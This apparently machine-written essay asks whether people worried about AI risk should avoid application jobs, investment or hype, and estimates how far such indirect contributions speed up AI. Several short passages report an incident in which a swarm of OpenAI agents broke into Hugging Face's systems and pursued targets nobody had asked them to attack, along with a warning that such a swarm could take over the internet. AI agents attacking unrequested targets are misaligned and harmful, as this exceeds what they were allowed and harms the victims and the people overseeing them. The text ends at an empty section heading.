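# Should AI safety researchers avoid AI applications work, funding, or investment in AI companies?

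## The question and the ways an indirect contribution could speed up AI

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Many people who do or support this work refuse to do capabilities work, meaning work whose main result is that AI models can do more. Some also avoid building products on existing models, investing in AI companies, or publicising what new models can do, because they think these activities help the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These contributions are indirect because the person doesn't improve a model but may help pay for the next one.

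The choice often comes up in ordinary situations. An engineer who worries about AI has a job offer from a firm that sells legal software built on another company's model, where she would do no model training. A saver keeps his pension in an index fund, which buys shares in the big technology companies whether he likes it or not. A university researcher has early access to a new model and an invitation to show an audience what it can do. Any of them could stay out to avoid speeding up AI, a policy called withdrawal below. The engineer would give up a job and the researcher a platform, so it matters whether withdrawal would achieve anything.

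### A ranking of the options

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) answered a reader who asked how bad various ways of engaging with AI were. He called working directly on AI capabilities and working directly to fund that work "maximally bad", and thought that which was worse depended on the scale. He considered applications, the products and services built on existing models, less bad. They still worried him, and more so the more promising they were, because applications are how language models will attract more funding and capabilities work. He called spreading hype "not great", but doubted that anyone without a broadcast audience could do much harm by it, and assumed that a worried person would also mention the risks. He approved of tinkering with models and trying to break their safeguards, since this helps people understand the systems more than it advances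 them. Everyday use didn't worry him. His advice on shares depended on whether the company could run short of money.

Mowshowitz offered this ranking as a personal take and told readers to work out for themselves what speeds AI up and what helps align it (make it pursue the goals people want it to pursue). The ranking is of limited use because it orders kinds of action without giving magnitudes, and actions of the same kind differ enormously in size. For example, a $5,000 cheque to a developer counts as funding capabilities work, but a hit coding product, which may pay the same developer tens of millions of dollars a year in fees, is surely the larger contribution, wherever it ranks.

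If Mowshowitz is right, a product does harm in proportion to its success, so the better the engineer is at her job, the stronger the case against her taking it.

### Four routes to faster AI

Behind the ranking is a causal story that Mowshowitz only sketches. It has four parts, and they don't stand or fall together.

**Revenue.** The engineer's firm pays a developer each time its software calls the model, so better software that attracts more customers increases the developer's revenue. The developer spends some of that money on serving the calls, sales and overheads, and can spend the rest on researchers, chips and training runs. The pass-through is the fraction of an extra dollar that becomes extra spending on AI development. Rising revenue can also persuade investors to put in more, so a dollar of fees might in principle lead to more than a dollar of development spending. That spending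 must then produce acceleration, which is the amount of time by which an action brings forward a given level of AI capability. People have tried to estimate acceleration for a single job or investment. This process can fail at several points. For example, if a developer already has all the money it can use and is held back by a shortage of chips or ideas, another dollar of fees hardly changes when it reaches that level of capability.

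**Capital.** An investor who buys new shares gives the developer cash directly, rather than through its products or customers. People worried about AI have done a good deal of this. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic raised $580 million in its early days, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists who liked its safety-conscious pitch. (Worry about AI is common in these overlapping communities, one concerned with sound reasoning and the other with doing the most good.) Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The early round was about 0.7% of that, but it may have mattered more per dollar, since a young company that fails to raise money may not survive.

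**Talent.** People can speed up a developer by joining it, by training others who join it, or by making it look like a respectable place to work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that the company has recruited thousands of people and that many of them came because of some responsible practice it was known for. He tells new recruits to explain this to the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He presents this as a force for safety, and it may be one, but it also means that a reputation for caution helps a company that builds frontier models to recruit staff. Amodei grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz holds that people who go into AI intending to help end up, by default, working mainly on capabilities. He gives no figures, and Amodei is not a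 neutral source, so we can only guess how much this route speeds up AI.

**Attention.** If the researcher's demonstration goes well, some of the audience may become paying users, a few investors may look again at the company, and a student or two may change field. In these cases attention only feeds the other routes. It can also provoke rivals. Alexander thinks that the founding of OpenAI probably started a race with DeepMind. But attention is also the only route that can easily slow AI down instead. WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026, and that members of Congress from both parties were proposing bills to restrain AI soon afterwards. An impressive demonstration can sell a model or frighten people about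 it, and the researcher may not be able to control which happens.

### What would have happened anyway

To work out what her choice does through any of these routes, the engineer needs to estimate its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise. The first step is to estimate her prospective employer's effect. Suppose the firm pays an AI developer $1 million a year. If it closed, its customers would move to competing products, whose makers would pay the same developer an extra $800,000 a year to serve them. The firm's counterfactual effect on the developer's revenue is therefore $200,000 a year rather than the full $1 million.

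Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have supplied the same work or money. If the engineer turns down the job and the firm's second choice gets 90% as much done, her work is 90% replaceable, and the firm loses the remaining 10%. This estimate covers only that firm. The second choice may have left another AI company, which now has to fill that job. When these further vacancies are included, her refusal looks more like one engineer fewer in the whole industry, with the loss spread over many firms.

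The saver's effect depends mostly on who receives his money. In the primary market, a company sells new shares and keeps the proceeds, so if he puts $1,000 into a developer's new share issue, the developer has roughly $1,000 more to spend. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares among themselves, so if he buys the same shares on the exchange a month later, the $1,000 goes to whoever sold them. The developer then gains only to the extent that his purchase raises the share price, which lets it raise slightly more in its next share sale or pay staff with slightly fewer shares. Anthropic, for example, received the money of investors who bought new shares in its offering, but not the money of those who have since bought shares from them.

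### The premise that slower is safer

Tracing where money and engineers go is worthwhile only if faster AI is worse. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) is a well-known statement of that premise. Grace observed that people worried about AI mostly accepted already that they shouldn't actively speed it up. She wanted them to consider deliberately slowing it down, and not contributing to AI progress was only the most familiar of the ways she listed.

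Grace's case doesn't need a long delay. Even if huge efforts delayed AI by only a couple of years, safety research and policy work would continue during that time. Relations between countries would shift, and an agreement that had looked hopeless might become possible. Public opinion can change within weeks, as it did over the coronavirus in February 2020, so one year of delay might win the support needed for more. She adds that a year of delay provides eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny part needs to go to the problem. She also points out that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time, such as nuclear energy, human cloning and early recombinant DNA research. Still, she says she is unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term is a good idea, though she tentatively guesses that it is.

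Her reasons concern shifts of years, and an indirect contribution probably moves the date by far less. One can assume that an hour is worth its proportionate share of a year, but multiplying by the world's eight billion people doesn't show how much that share is worth. An hour's delay multiplied this way comes to over 900,000 person-years, which sounds like a lot, but it gives the people who were already working on AI safety only one more hour to work.

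The harm from speeding up AI also depends on when the time is lost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time had little ability to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Grace had already listed a related objection, that safety work may go best just before dangerous systems arrive, so anyone who can delay AI only by a limited amount should do it late. If this is right, an hour of acceleration caused in 2026 is worse than an hour caused in 2023. A contribution that shifts the whole course of AI forward by a day would take that day from the early period, when safety researchers had little to work with. The damage would come from money and labour that shorten the late period.

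### Objections to the premise

Delaying AI could delay medical cures, a harm Amodei illustrates with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, every month of delay means more deaths among people now alive. Grace replies that narrower AI systems, built from current techniques, could deliver much of the medical progress without the dangerous kind of AI, though she notes that others disagree. One of her own examples of restraint weakens her case. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing half a million people a year worldwide. The ban shows that societies can hold a technology back, but it also illustrates the harm that doing so can cause. The strength of the objection to delay depends on how likely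 one thinks catastrophe is. It looks weak beside the possible loss of everyone if the risk is one in ten, but very strong if the risk is one in a million.

Another worry is that only the more careful developers will slow down. Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt the ones most capable of feeling shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether people would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He said the dates were invented and conceded that a gap of thirty years might change the answer. The objection applies more strongly to individual withdrawal than to regulation, because a law can bind every company in a country. Worried engineers and donors who stay away withhold their help only from the developers they would have been willing to join or fund, which are presumably the more careful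 ones.

Grace's answer is that people are too quick to assume that they're in a race at all. She sets out a game with two players, each of whom can build powerful AI or hold off. Building costs one unit. If anyone builds, there's a 50% chance that everyone loses ten units, which stands for the destruction of the world. If the world survives, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. The expected payoffs to you are these:

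| | The other builds | The other holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **You build** | −6 | −1 |
| **You hold off** | −10 | 0 |

The best move is to do whatever the other player does, so two players who can each see that the other is holding off have no reason to start. With these payoffs, if the chance of destruction is below 45%, the game becomes a true arms race, in which building is always better. Above 90%, building is never better. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and she doesn't claim that they describe the United States and China. But the game does show that "they will build it anyway" doesn't settle whether to build without some view of how dangerous the AI is. This is less comforting for the many worried people who put the danger at 10%, because at that level the same payoffs favor building.

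In a more elaborate model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed, and each side's safety work also makes its opponent somewhat safer. In some settings, the best policy is to put all effort into safety, even when the chance of doom is only 7% and the opponent puts all its effort into speed, because making the likely winner safer can be worth more than an even chance of winning unsafely.

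The last objection concerns the safety community's relationship with AI developers. Alexander described it as something like an alliance, in which developers fund safety teams and let them work with the latest models. Open hostility might end that, and might turn the many AI researchers with no firm view against safety as a cause. Grace thinks this gets the morals backwards. The researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and the median researcher surveyed put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5 to 10%. If developers would retaliate, she says, people should call that a risk of punishment and stop describing caution as betrayal. The dispute is mostly about campaigns, since an engineer who politely declines a job offer is hardly being hostile.

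### The argument in late 2026

In 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Elon Musk signed it, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. On 12 September 2026 Amodei changed his position, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He warned that a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, might be able to take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, limits on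 the rate of unchecked progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction.

Two days later, President Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In a later post, which Townhall quoted in *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026), he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. The Townhall column also gives the case for this position, which is that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and that rules Anthropic and OpenAI can afford would shut out smaller competitors. The suspicion about motives has some basis, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. Alberto,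 in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), reports that Xi Jinping also rejected Amodei's proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook".

The developers then took steps themselves. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it would wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to research that model's successors. The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

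Some think this is still much too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) says he thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly, according to figures that 80,000 Hours cites in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The president can still veto any bill Congress passes.

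The view that slower AI development would be safer is no longer confined to the developers' critics. But Amodei wants companies to slow down together, so that none of them gives up its position, and his plan for improving the industry relies on Anthropic continuing to attract recruits and customers. He can therefore want the engineer to take the job without contradicting his essay. The delays also complicate the causal argument for withdrawal. While Anthropic holds back a training run for safety reasons, money doesn't determine when the run happens, so an extra dollar of fees in December can't bring it forward, though Anthropic will still have that dollar in January.

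## Estimating how much a contribution speeds up AI

Estimating the effect of any of these routes means converting a sum of money into a length of time. This takes five steps, and the legal software firm can illustrate the first three.

1. Work out how much money the contribution brings in, and over what period. The firm pays the developer $1 million a year.
2. Multiply by the pass-through. If the developer puts half of each extra dollar into chips, data centres and research, $500,000 of the million counts.
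3. Subtract what others would have supplied. Competitors would have replaced 80% of the firm's fees, which leaves $100,000.
4. Divide by everything the industry spends on AI in the same period. The result is a fraction, x.
5. Convert x into time.

The last step requires an assumption about how spending turns into progress. The simplest is that the rate of progress is proportional to S^a, where S is total spending and a is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling spending would double the rate of progress if a were 1, but raises it by only 41% if a is 0.5. A value below 1 means that returns diminish, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and the best ideas get funded first.

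Raising S by a small fraction x multiplies the pace by (1 + x)^a, which is very nearly 1 + ax. If the extra money lasts for a period D, the field covers in that time the ground it would otherwise have covered in D(1 + ax). It comes out ahead by

time saved ≈ a · x · D

If *a* is 0.5, spending 2% more for one year brings AI progress forward by 0.5 × 0.02 × 365 days, or a little under four days. This estimate doesn't depend on when the level of AI one is worried about arrives, as long as it arrives after the extra spending has had its effect.

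### Where the rule fails

The rule overstates the effect when something other than money limits developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists researchers, data, and chips (for experiments, for training models and for running them) as possible constraints. If two of these are strong complements, so that more of one is useless without more of the other, the scarcer one limits how fast AI advances.

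There were signs of tight supply in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending (money for buildings, chips and other equipment) by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Microsoft had the money but couldn't use it on time, so any extra money would presumably have waited too. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year. When supply is this tight, some extra spending just raises chip prices and takes chips from other buyers.

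AI models now help to build their successors, but this feedback is less of a problem for the rule than it first appears. If the pace of progress depends only on how advanced AI is, an hour saved today brings dangerous systems forward by an hour, rather than growing into days. The extra push puts the field where it would have been an hour later, and the field then follows the same path an hour early. If progress is explosive, the gap in capability between the histories with and without the push keeps widening, but the gap in time is still an hour.

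If outside forces set the pace instead, such as budgets that grow every year regardless of what the models can do, the time a contribution saves shrinks as progress speeds up. If progress is twice as fast when the dangerous system arrives, the field will make an hour's worth of progress at today's pace in half an hour, so a contribution that puts the field an hour ahead today will bring that system forward by only half an hour.

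A contribution can speed up AI much more than the rule implies if it raises spending for many years. If one product's success leads a large company to enter the race and stay in it, spending is higher in every following year, and D is no longer one year. A 1% rise that lasts eight years could save about eight times as much time as one that lasts a year. This is the main way a modest sum could have a large effect, and also the hardest to estimate in advance.

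### The argument over ChatGPT

The most instructive attempt at this calculation concerns OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, whose success surprised the company. According to an account of the launch that Willison (2023) quotes on his blog, employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it within five days.

Two months later the safety researcher Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), a defence of work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano had worked on it as a step towards harder safety problems. Critics thought it had sped up AI by making it more profitable. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT alone was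 equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

Christiano called the $10 billion unreasonable and asked how much was invested in AI in total. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He thought the total varied by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation was due to the success or failure of products. That half came to $50 billion to $125 billion, so ChatGPT had to account for 8% to 20% of it for the $10 billion figure to be right. He found that plausible because ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product of the previous few years.

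Christiano and Habryka had different investment totals in mind. Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting, he agreed that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2 to 5%. He guessed that such an increase could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. The rule with a at 0.5 gives four to nine days for one year, which is close to his guess. Overall, Christiano guessed that the release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

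Another commenter thought that Habryka's total was inflated and that the big companies were spending about $50 billion in total. If ChatGPT added $10 billion to a total of $50 billion, the rule gives about five weeks. So different estimates of total spending can, on their own, produce a disagreement as large as the one between the two men.

Much of their remaining disagreement was about what kind of investment ChatGPT had attracted. Habryka expected it to fund work aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment does, so he counted each dollar as three to five dollars of average AI investment. He had long guessed ("randomly", he says) that a dollar put into applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar put into AGI research. The two guesses are consistent if between a tenth and a quarter of all AI money goes to AGI research. A dollar of research is then worth three to five average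 dollars, and a dollar of applications is worth 0.3 to 0.5. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, and Habryka then added a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. He offered no data for the ten-to-one ratio and said he was hugely uncertain about it, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

They also disagreed about replaceability. Christiano thought that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 (in March 2023). He suggested asking how many dollars of investment had moved forward in time, and how far. If $10 billion arrives three months early, a matching shortfall later nearly cancels the effect of the extra spending. When total spending is growing by 50% a year, the rule leaves only about a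 tenth of the original effect, because the $10 billion is a slightly larger share of total spending when it arrives early.

Habryka answered that Anthropic was the only other capabilities lab that had set up its own RLHF training, and it had many of the same people. Christiano thought that training a model on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that apparently had not been trained with RLHF and behaved so badly that one commenter called it "economically unviable". Another commenter blamed the poor quality of Microsoft's training. The episode is some evidence for Habryka's view of RLHF, but little evidence about whether investors would have taken notice by the spring anyway.

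The boom since then doesn't settle the matter either. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. If ChatGPT made this boom start one month sooner, then at that growth rate spending would be about 5% higher at every later date, or some $36 billion higher in 2026 alone. This is several times Habryka's figure, yet AGI would arrive at most a month sooner, because the same events would happen a month earlier. A very large effect on spending can go with a fairly small effect on timing, which is a good reason to argue about weeks rather than dollars, as Christiano wanted to.

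Christiano also complained more generally that estimates like Habryka's add up to far more than the total investment. OpenAI's existence, Google's leadership, Microsoft's money and the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) could each be credited with billions. But counterfactual effects don't have to add up to the total. As a commenter pointed out, if two founders start a company that neither would have started alone, each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole company, and the sum is two companies. Christiano himself gave a statistical version of this point. Because the variances of independent causes add up, rather than their effects, a hundred causes could each shift investment by $10 billion if it typically varies by $100 billion (100 × 10² = 100²). His complaint still works as a check, since there's something wrong with the reasoning that credits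 ChatGPT with $10 billion if it would credit thousands of other things with the same amount.

Even on Habryka's figures, the most successful AI product in history brought AGI forward by about four months at most. A product with a thousandth of that effect would bring it forward by less than three hours.

Christiano also doubted that the weeks of delay would do much good. He argued that holding back a useful technique leads people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress then catches up faster and more abruptly. He expected this to "claw back most of the benefits" of the delay. If he's right, the rule's estimate should be reduced further, perhaps by a lot.

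### Evidence on labour and computing power

So far, the value of a has been a round number chosen for convenience. Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures needed to check it. In their model, an AI's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and one estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 13 every year.

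At that pace, 1% more compute for a model trained this year equals about 1.4 days of progress. The rule gives 3.65 × *a* days for a 1% increase over one year, so *a* is about 0.4. If the extra money also funds 1% more research, and that speeds up discoveries by the full 1%, *a* rises to about 0.8. The true value is probably between the two, because simultaneous research has diminishing returns. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as a more recent estimate suggests, extra training compute alone gives an *a* of only about 0.26. A value of 0.5 is therefore reasonable, but so is half or nearly double that, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that there is little data on training compute since 2024.

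Including a person's labour in the calculation requires converting it into money. One estimate puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training a model. If a company spends its budget sensibly, the last dollar it spends on salaries should buy as much progress as the last dollar it spends on chips. In that case, 1% more researchers raises research effort by about a third of 1%, and an engineer doing capabilities work for $500,000 a year counts as $500,000 of spending, before adjusting for replaceability. This figure will be too low for exceptional people, whose work is worth more to their employers than their salaries.

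Christiano is presumably such a case. He wildly guesses that his RLHF and language model work at OpenAI put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period. Over four years, a 0.3% speedup is about four days, which fits his guess of "a few days". The field was tiny then, but with a = 0.5, raising the pace by 0.3% in 2026 would require adding more than $4 billion a year.

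It's less clear what happens when labour grows and computing power doesn't. One study that Cunningham and colleagues review tried to measure how easily one can replace the other in AI research, but the results were inconclusive. Chips may matter more, for two reasons. First, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs, so a new researcher needs a good deal of hardware to be useful. Second, algorithmic improvements seem to help mostly at large scale. One estimate puts the yearly gain at a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for frontier ones. In the extreme version of this view, better algorithms achieve nothing until there's enough computing power to exploit them, and an extra engineer at a company short of chips barely speeds up AI progress.

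AI models may be changing this by doing some of the researchers' work. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A developer can buy this labour without recruiting anyone. That would weaken the talent route and raise *a* until experiments became the bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, that is about 9% a point. They think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put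 the true return below 9%, but they expect the return to rise. If AI research does become self-sustaining, later funding will matter less because progress will no longer depend on it, though earlier funding will have brought the whole process forward by whatever time it saved.

### The sum for 2026

Fitzgerald puts the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026, as of late October, at $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon accounts for $220 billion of it, Google for about $200 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for about $140 billion. Taking $730 billion as the total and 0.5 as a, an extra $1 million spent over one year saves

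0.5 × ($1 million ÷ $730 billion) × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 22 seconds

before any discount for pass-through or replaceability. The legal software firm's $100,000 saves about two seconds. A contribution of $1 billion saves six hours.

The total only approximates AI spending. It includes some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, and it leaves out researchers' pay and every other company. SpaceX alone planned to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the big data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. The table changes one assumption at a time.

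| Assumption changed | Time saved by $1 million over one year |
|---|---|
| None | 22 seconds |
| Add SpaceX's spending to the total | 19 seconds |
| Use the 2027 estimate as the total | 14 seconds |
| Count only frontier development, taken as $100 billion | 2 minutes 38 seconds |
| a = 0.25 | 11 seconds |
| a = 0.8 | 35 seconds |
| 80% replaceable | 4 seconds |
| 99% replaceable | 0.2 seconds |

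Using the lowest value for every input gives an estimated speedup of less than a tenth of a second, and using the highest gives just over four minutes. The estimates differ by a factor of several thousand, but all are under an hour.

The $100 billion total for frontier development is only an illustration. If the total counts only frontier development, the contribution must also count only the money that reaches frontier development. When a company spends a contribution in the usual proportions, about 14% goes there, and 14% of 2 minutes 38 seconds is again 22 seconds. The narrower total therefore changes the answer only when a larger share than average goes to frontier development, as with an investment in a company that does little except train frontier models. Habryka was making the same distinction with his multiplier.

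Pass-through is the part of the estimate with the worst evidence. The four companies spent $496.7 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Google and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. The four companies' capital spending rose by $239 billion over the year, while their cash from operations rose by only $96 billion, so they are evidently willing to spend ahead of their income. An extra dollar of revenue may go entirely into data centres, or it may just mean that they borrow a dollar less.

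The same is true of the frontier developers. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic an outlier, but Cunningham and colleagues say that most of the developers' spending depends on outside investment and investors' expectations. If so, revenue matters mainly as a signal to investors. The pass-through of a dollar of fees is well above one if it leads investors to put in three more, but may be near zero if they were expecting that dollar anyway. Cunningham and colleagues ask for credible data on how developers' financing costs respond to better models, which would help distinguish these cases.

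Because total spending is growing fast, a fixed sum speeds up AI by less each year. At the growth rate of late 2026, $1 million speeds it up by only about half as much as it would have a year earlier. However, if Amodei is right that the period just before dangerous systems arrive is the most useful for safety work, each second lost late matters more than one lost early.

### From seconds to lives

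Whether 22 seconds matters depends on the value of delaying AI. Suppose that a one-year delay would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that delay would save 80 million expected lives, or about two and a half per second. The $1 million that speeds up AI by 22 seconds would then cause about 55 expected deaths, or roughly one for every $18,000. The firm's $100,000 would cause five or six.

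This number is surprisingly large for such a small delay, and it depends entirely on the assumed one percentage point. It also assumes that each second is worth its proportionate share of a year, when in reality a few seconds probably make no difference almost every time and a great difference very rarely. A later section discusses the moral question of whether anyone should feel bound by effects of this kind. The uncertainty in the table also carries over, so its extreme values give an expected loss for $1 million of anywhere from about a fifth of a life to more than 600 lives.

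The estimate should also count the lives lost by delaying AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year, or around 40 every 22 seconds. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, getting it 22 seconds sooner would save about 20 lives. On these assumptions, the harm from the $1 million (55 lives) is still larger than the benefit (20 lives). The two would balance if a year's delay cut the risk of extinction by a little under 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year's delay would cut it by only 0.1 points should conclude that the firm's fees prevent more deaths than they cause.

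That comparison counts only people alive today. Delay looks far better if we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, since a late cure would do them very little harm. But a contribution's harm and benefit are both proportional to the time it saves, so we can use a more precise estimate of the seconds to judge how much the contribution matters, though not whether it does harm or good.

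## Deciding whether to work on an AI application

An application's revenue is often the wrong sum to use in the rule for turning money into time. A company that sells legal software pays part of its revenue to an AI developer. But when an AI developer buys a coding tool, it is spending money, and the tool speeds up AI only if it helps the developer's research more than spending the same money elsewhere would have. So anyone judging a job should first work out how the product affects AI development.

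| Kind of application | Main route to faster AI | What would show how strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Products that pay developers for model use, such as legal software | Revenue | The firm's bill for model use |
| Coding and research tools that developers use themselves | Faster research | How many customers train frontier models, and how much time the tool saves them |
| Training environments and data sold to developers | More capable models | Whether developers train on the product |
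| Products far from AI research that pay developers little, such as a phone app with its own small model | Attention and talent | Where the staff would otherwise work |
| Tools meant to reduce risk | Any of the above, set against the benefit | Who buys the tool, and what else it can automate |

A product can belong in several rows. A popular coding assistant, for example, pays developers for model use and also saves their engineers time.

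### A year of work on legal software

Suppose the engineer takes the job and adds $500,000 to the firm's yearly revenue. The firm pays 40% of its revenue, or $200,000, to the companies whose models it uses. Half of that covers the cost of running the models and other overheads, leaving $100,000 for research and new chips. Half of the remainder would have reached developers anyway, because the firm would have hired someone else or its customers would have bought a competing product, so the engineer's work adds $50,000. The four biggest spenders planned to spend $730 billion in 2026, so the extra $50,000 brings AI forward by about one second.

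All three shares are assumptions, but the engineer can replace the first with a real figure by asking what share of revenue the firm spends on models. This will vary a lot between firms, because software that calls a model once to summarise a contract costs little to run, while an agent that reads thousands of documents may cost most of the subscription fee. A firm that runs a freely downloadable model on rented servers pays the frontier developers nothing, though it still adds to the demand for chips.

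The second share, the pass-through, is the amount spent on AI development per dollar of fees. If each dollar of fees persuades investors to put in three more, and developers spend all four on AI development, the pass-through is four instead of a half, and the estimate for the engineer rises from about one second to about nine seconds.

The third share probably overstates how much difference she makes. In the first section's example, competitors replaced 80% of the firm's fees, and the firm's second choice got 90% as much done. Applying both discounts leaves $2,000 of the $100,000, and the effect falls to about a twentieth of a second. This is somewhat too low, because the second choice may leave a job empty elsewhere. At the other extreme, if she were the only reason the firm reached $100 million in yearly revenue, the original shares would give a little under four minutes.

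Even a second matters if the stakes are high enough. On the previous section's assumptions, it means a net loss of one or two expected lives, and the engineer would have to weigh that against whatever good the software does.

### Attention and talent

Some products bring AI developers so little in fees that the money hardly matters. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that products peripheral to AI research, such as tools that automate negotiation, can affect timelines in only two ways. They can add to the general hype and so increase investment, which speeds AI up, or they can draw talented people away from other areas of AI, which slows it down. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the net effect to be very small. If such a tool is useful, its usefulness will very probably matter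 more than its effect on timelines.

They leave out the fees for the tool's model use, but these make little difference for a modest product, as the legal software example shows. The talent effect could easily be larger. An engineer who does capabilities work for $500,000 a year brings AI forward by about 11 seconds, or about five if she is half replaceable. So if one in five of the legal software firm's engineers would otherwise do such work, its hiring slows AI about as much as its fees speed it up.

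A worried engineer can't claim this benefit, because she wouldn't work for a frontier developer even if the firm didn't hire her. If she takes the job, the candidate she beat has to look elsewhere and may join a frontier developer. How often this happens depends on whether application firms and frontier developers want the same people. For example, a firm that needs someone to build its website is hardly competing with Anthropic for researchers.

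People who leave frontier developers for a start-up may later end up back at one. Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) reports that Google hired staff from the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025 and licensed its technology, after OpenAI had tried to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive now runs Google's platform for coding agents. In 2024 Google made a similar deal with Character AI and rehired one of its founders, who has since moved to OpenAI. An engineer who joins a start-up because it isn't a frontier developer should consider who might buy it or hire its staff.

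### Tools that speed up research

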